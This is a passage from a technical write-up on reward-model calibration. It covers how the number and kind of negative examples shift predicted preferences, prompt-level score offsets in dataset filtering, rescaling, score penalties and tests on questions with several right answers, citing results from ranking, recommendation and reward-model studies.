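| Move one bad response to the top of its prompt | Hardly change | Hardly changes | Changes for that prompt |

### How the number of negatives shifts a probability

The number of negatives matters most for a model that judges one response at a time. If training includes k negatives for every positive, the ideal score is

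r(x, y) = log p₊(y|x) − log p₋(y|x) − log k

If a response is as likely to come from the positives as from the negatives, a model trained with one negative per positive gives it a score of 0, or a 50% probability of being a positive. A model trained with nine gives it a score of −log 9 ≈ −2.2, or a 10% probability. Each prediction is right for the mixture the model was trained on but wrong for a mixture with a different ratio. A developer can correct for this by adding log(k in training / k in use) to every score, where k is the number of negatives per positive.

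The −log k term cancels in a comparison between two responses to the same prompt because both scores include it. A developer who uses the Bradley–Terry loss therefore doesn't need to correct for it when adding more negatives of the same kind.

Adding negatives of another kind can change the log ratios of different answers by different amounts, so no single constant can undo the change. In the earlier example of the neighbour's safe, making half of the negatives off-prompt lowered the refusal's log ratio by 0.41 and raised the specific answer's by 0.69. The refusal's predicted chance of beating the specific answer therefore fell from 80% to 57%, although the labellers' preferences stayed the same. If two specific answers almost never occur under other prompts, the predicted chance of one beating the other would stay the same.

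The choice of test pairs can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model is 80% confident in each of 100 on-prompt comparisons but gets only 65 right. Its calibration error is 0.15. If the developer adds 300 off-prompt comparisons on which the model is 99% confident and 99% accurate, the overall error drops to under 0.04. The on-prompt predictions are still as poorly calibrated as before, so a developer should measure their error separately.

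### Overconfident recommendations

Recommendation systems show how large the shift can be. Petrov and Macdonald (2023), in *gSASRec*, studied SASRec, a model that predicts which item a user will choose next. It trains on one random negative per positive and classifies each item separately. They proved that its predictions converge to

learned log-odds = true log-odds + log(number of possible negatives / k)

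One of their datasets, MovieLens-1M, has 3,416 films. With one negative per positive, the shift is log 3,415 ≈ 8.1, so a film with a 1% chance of being next gets a predicted probability of 97%. Only one film can be next, so a user's probabilities should add up to about 1, but for one user in the data, SASRec's added up to 338.

The correction multiplies the positive's part of the loss by the sampling rate, which is k divided by the number of possible negatives. In theory, the model then converges to the true probabilities. A corrected model's probabilities for the same user added up to 1.06. On a video game dataset, the average predicted probability also closely matched the share of correct recommendations for lists of 1 to 100 items.

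The correction also improved the ranking. With one negative per positive, nDCG over the top ten films rose from 0.126 to 0.158. This is surprising, because adding the same amount to every item's log-odds shouldn't change their order. Petrov and Macdonald suggest that when all the top items have probabilities near 1, the model learns to separate them from the bottom items rather than from each other. If so, the benefit comes from how the model trains. Using more negatives can replace the correction, since with 256 negatives the model scored 0.170 without it and 0.167 with it.

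They also argue that overconfidence can't be defined for pairwise losses, since these depend only on differences between scores. That is true of the probability that a single response is good, but a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss still predicts how often one response will beat another, and that prediction can be too confident.

### Rankers tested on unfamiliar negatives

Penha and Hauff (2021), in *On the Calibration and Uncertainty of Neural Learning to Rank Models*, trained BERT cross-encoders to choose the next reply in an online conversation, using equal numbers of real replies and BM25 negatives. They then measured the models' calibration when the negatives were retrieved by BM25, chosen at random, or chosen because their vector representations were close to the conversation's.

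The calibration error was on average 7.9 times as high on the two unfamiliar kinds as on BM25 negatives. The ratio is more reliable than the errors themselves, because the paper's text and its table disagree about their size by a factor of ten. The models also became much worse at picking the real reply out of ten:

| Dataset | BM25 negatives | Random negatives | Negatives with similar vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
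| MANtIS (14 Stack Exchange sites) | 61.5% | 26.3% | 31.0% |
| MSDialog (Microsoft product support) | 65.2% | 29.8% | 23.9% |
| Ubuntu chat | 83.4% | 31.8% | 18.2% |

The drop on random negatives is surprising because these are normally the easiest. BM25 negatives share many words with the conversation, so the models may have learned to treat shared words as a sign of a bad reply, a sign that random replies lack. RUBER-Large had a similar weakness after training only on negatives that shared words with the conversation.

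When Penha and Hauff also raised the number of negatives per real reply in the test, the predicted probabilities moved away from the observed rates, as one would expect from the log k shift. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models reduced the calibration error by 14% on average, which was much too little to make up for the effect of unfamiliar negatives.

By analogy, a reward model trained only on on-prompt pairs might give unreliable probabilities for off-topic responses, and adding off-prompt negatives should help with those. There is no similar reason to expect off-prompt negatives to improve the probabilities for two on-topic responses. The study supports this only indirectly, because it trained all the models on BM25 negatives and varied only the test negatives.

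### Rescaling the scores after training

If the predicted preferences are generally too confident, a developer can correct them without changing the training data. The simplest method, usually called *temperature scaling*, divides every score by a constant chosen on held-out pairs. For example, if predictions of 80% come true 65% of the time, the gap between the two scores should be 0.62 instead of 1.39, so the constant is about 2.2. Dividing by this constant doesn't change how the responses are ranked.

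*Not All Relevance Scores are Equal* (2021) argues that neural relevance scores aren't calibrated across queries. It therefore proposes measuring calibration in search by checking predictions only for pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant document from the same query. A reward model's predicted preferences also apply only between responses to the same prompt.

Other researchers want the score itself to have a meaning, such as a grade from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). *Explain then Rank* (Yu, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways to do this for a BERT reranker. In one, Llama 2 13B wrote explanations of a document's relevance, and a newly trained ranker scored the explanations instead of the document. The table gives the results on web search queries.

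| Method | nDCG | Calibration error | Error averaged over grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reranker | 0.799 | 0.320 | 1.205 |
| Scores rescaled afterwards | 0.799 | 0.125 | 1.141 |
| Retrained with a calibrated loss | 0.776 | 0.221 | 1.093 |
| Explanations of the model's own verdict | 0.815 | 0.067 | 0.996 |
| Explanations for and against relevance | 0.822 | 0.428 | 0.862 |

Rescaling cut the ordinary calibration error by more than half without changing the ranking. But about 58% of the documents have the lowest grade, so a model can keep this error low by giving almost every document a low score. The error in the last column gives each grade equal weight, and rescaling reduced it only slightly. The last method was the best on one of these measures and the worst on the other.

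Yu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could predict which queries the search engine handled badly, which requires scores that are comparable across queries. They used two standard prediction methods. Rescaling changed the correlation between predicted and actual performance from 0.18 to 0.20 for the first method and from 0.00 to −0.17 for the second. Explanations for and against relevance gave the highest correlations, 0.27 and 0.18. With only 67 test queries, differences of this size are uncertain.

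Rescaling is unlikely to help much here, because a formula that always turns higher scores into higher scores keeps all responses in the same order, even across prompts. Such a formula can correct the probabilities but not a prompt offset.

### Selecting responses from many prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how well reward models filter a dataset. They pooled the responses to many prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores and averaged their human helpfulness ratings, which range from 0 to 4. Prompt offsets matter in this task because it compares scores across prompts.

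They first tested whether training on the right level for each prompt improves the selection. Their models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, learned from 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. For each prompt, the average squared difference between scores and ratings splits into two parts:

squared error = error in the differences between responses + (mean score − mean rating)²

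The first part teaches the model how responses to one prompt compare, and the second teaches it how good those responses are on average. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one version with the correct mean ratings, one with the mean ratings shuffled among the prompts, and one without the second part. They trained each version five times and tested the models on 1,123 new prompts.

| Parameters | Mean ratings in training | Average rating of selected set | Accuracy on pairs within a prompt |
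|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Omitted | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | Omitted | 3.20 | 74.2% |

Random selection would give 2.85, and selection by the human ratings themselves would give 3.81. Models trained with the correct means selected a better set in all five repetitions. For the larger model, including the means added 0.118 (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160), which makes the improvement over random selection about a third larger. But at both sizes, the version without means had the highest accuracy within prompts, so a developer who chose a model by the usual kind of benchmark would have picked one that selected worse data.

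A second experiment included the Bradley–Terry loss. Here the models learned from 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs, and the figures are for 1.7 billion parameters.

| Training | Average rating of selected set | Accuracy on pairs within a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, correct means | 3.22 | 68.1% |
| Ratings, shuffled means | 3.14 | 66.4% |
| Ratings, means omitted | 3.16 | 65.0% |
| Bradley–Terry loss | 3.04 | 66.8% |

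The model trained on ratings with correct means beat the Bradley–Terry model by 0.18 points in selection across prompts. When each model picked the best of four responses to every prompt, the difference was only 0.016 and could easily be due to chance. The free offset can't explain all of the 0.18-point gap, because the model trained without the means has the same free offset and still selected a better set than the Bradley–Terry model. The size of the rating differences may carry useful information that a preference alone lacks, though a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that used those differences improved the selection only slightly, to 3.07.

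Adding off-prompt responses as negatives does not determine the offset for each prompt, because both responses in a pair are still scored against the same prompt and the offset cancels. Pairs that also change the prompt can determine it, but the resulting scores measure how specific a response is to its prompt. A developer who filtered a dataset by those scores would therefore favour rare prompts.

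### Subtracting each prompt's average score

Removing the offset made the selected set worse for all six released reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had audited. It should have helped if the offset were arbitrary. For each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, they sampled 12 extra responses from two small language models and subtracted the average score of these responses from the scores of the original ones. This left the order within each prompt unchanged.

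| Reward model | Share of selected set replaced | Average rating of those removed | Average rating of those added | Change in selected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.33 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.26 |
| Tulu 3 | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.13 |
| URM | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.15 |
| DPA (Mistral) | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.07 |

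The first three models learned from pairwise preferences, which don't determine the offset for each prompt. Even so, subtracting each prompt's average score removed useful information. About a quarter of the variation in the human ratings lies between prompts, and the models' average scores partly tracked these differences, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.58. When a fixed instruction such as "Please respond" replaced the prompts, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. As with the wrong-prompt margins, the models had apparently generalised beyond what the loss requires.

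The offsets were far from perfect, though. With the original scores, choosing better how many responses to take from each prompt could have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order of responses within each prompt could then have added only 0.04 to 0.06.

Subtracting the averages also hurt results on other data. On a set of instructions that software can check, the share of selected responses that followed the instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, the selected content got worse for five of the six models, though one of these drops was within the margin of error. Two closed models acting as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 rating points on HelpSteer.

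It is less clear how much this matters for a policy trained on the selected data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained policies on data filtered with and without the subtraction and found no difference, but their judges were too inconsistent to rule one out.

Even the unadjusted scores don't mean the same thing on different datasets. A cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26 to 35% in the other half. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46 to 60% for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect better responses in HelpSteer2, because the average rating of the selected responses stayed similar. But the share of selected responses rated below 2 rose from at most 3% to between 3 and 9%, so a response that passed the same cut-off was more likely to be poor. The comparison is less exact because the two datasets had different raters.

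A large wrong-prompt margin doesn't guarantee good selection either. Among the models compared on HelpSteer, the one with the largest margin selected a set rated 0.04 to 0.09 points below the best. Even if off-prompt negatives widen the margin, they may not make scores more comparable.

### Keeping the scores near zero

Some developers add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss to stop the scores from drifting. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a penalty that pushes the scores in each training batch to add up to zero. A reward model computes its score from its internal state, so an internal state of unusual size can produce an extreme score. They identify large variation in this size as the main reason reward models do badly on unfamiliar data, and the penalty reduces that variation.

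With eight-billion-parameter models, the penalty raised accuracy on difficult preference tests by more than 5%. A policy trained with the resulting reward model wrote responses that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2. These improvements in choosing good responses don't imply that the probabilities are more accurate. Scores of 3 and −3 already add up to zero, so the penalty doesn't directly limit how confident the model can be about a comparison. Fan and colleagues' centring penalty does limit this confidence, because it acts on each score separately.

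Neither penalty makes the prompt offsets correct. In a single batch, an offset of 5 for one prompt can cancel an offset of −5 for another. Over many shuffled batches they will often fail to cancel, so the sum-to-zero penalty should tend to shrink both. But it would also shrink the offset of a prompt whose responses really are better than average, and the experiments with subtracted averages suggest that this could remove useful information.

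### Several right answers

The Ties part of RewardBench 2 tests how a reward model spaces its scores within a prompt. It uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers has to be larger than the spread among the right ones.

Suppose a reward model scores the correct answers "red", "green" and "indigo" at 4.0, 3.6 and 3.1, and the wrong answer "brown" at 2.9. It has ranked the answers correctly, but the correct ones differ by up to 0.9, while the lowest of them is only 0.2 above the wrong one. The model also predicts that people would prefer "red" to "indigo" 71% of the time, although the question gives no reason to prefer either.

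Off-prompt negatives could make this spacing worse. "Red" is a common answer to other questions and "indigo" is a rare one, so random negatives would lower the score of "red" for a reason unrelated to the rainbow. In the comparison by Srivastava and colleagues, however, RRM raised the Ties score slightly and the Focus score, which measures staying on topic, much more. Any harm to short, common answers was therefore too small to lower the overall Ties score.

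Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that reward models whose scores varied more between prompts tended to do worse on Ties, with a correlation of −0.61 across 14 models. The 95% interval runs from −0.96 to −0.02, and several of the models belong to the same families, so this is weak evidence of a connection.

The Ties results are the closest evidence on how changing the negatives affects a reward model's calibration, but they cannot show whether preferences predicted with 80% probability are correct 80% of the time. Penha and Hauff measured this for rankers but changed only the test negatives. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski changed the training targets and kept the responses the same. A direct test would train the same reward model with and without off-prompt responses and compare each version's predictions with human choices on new on-prompt pairs, reporting results for refusals and other stock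 replies separately.
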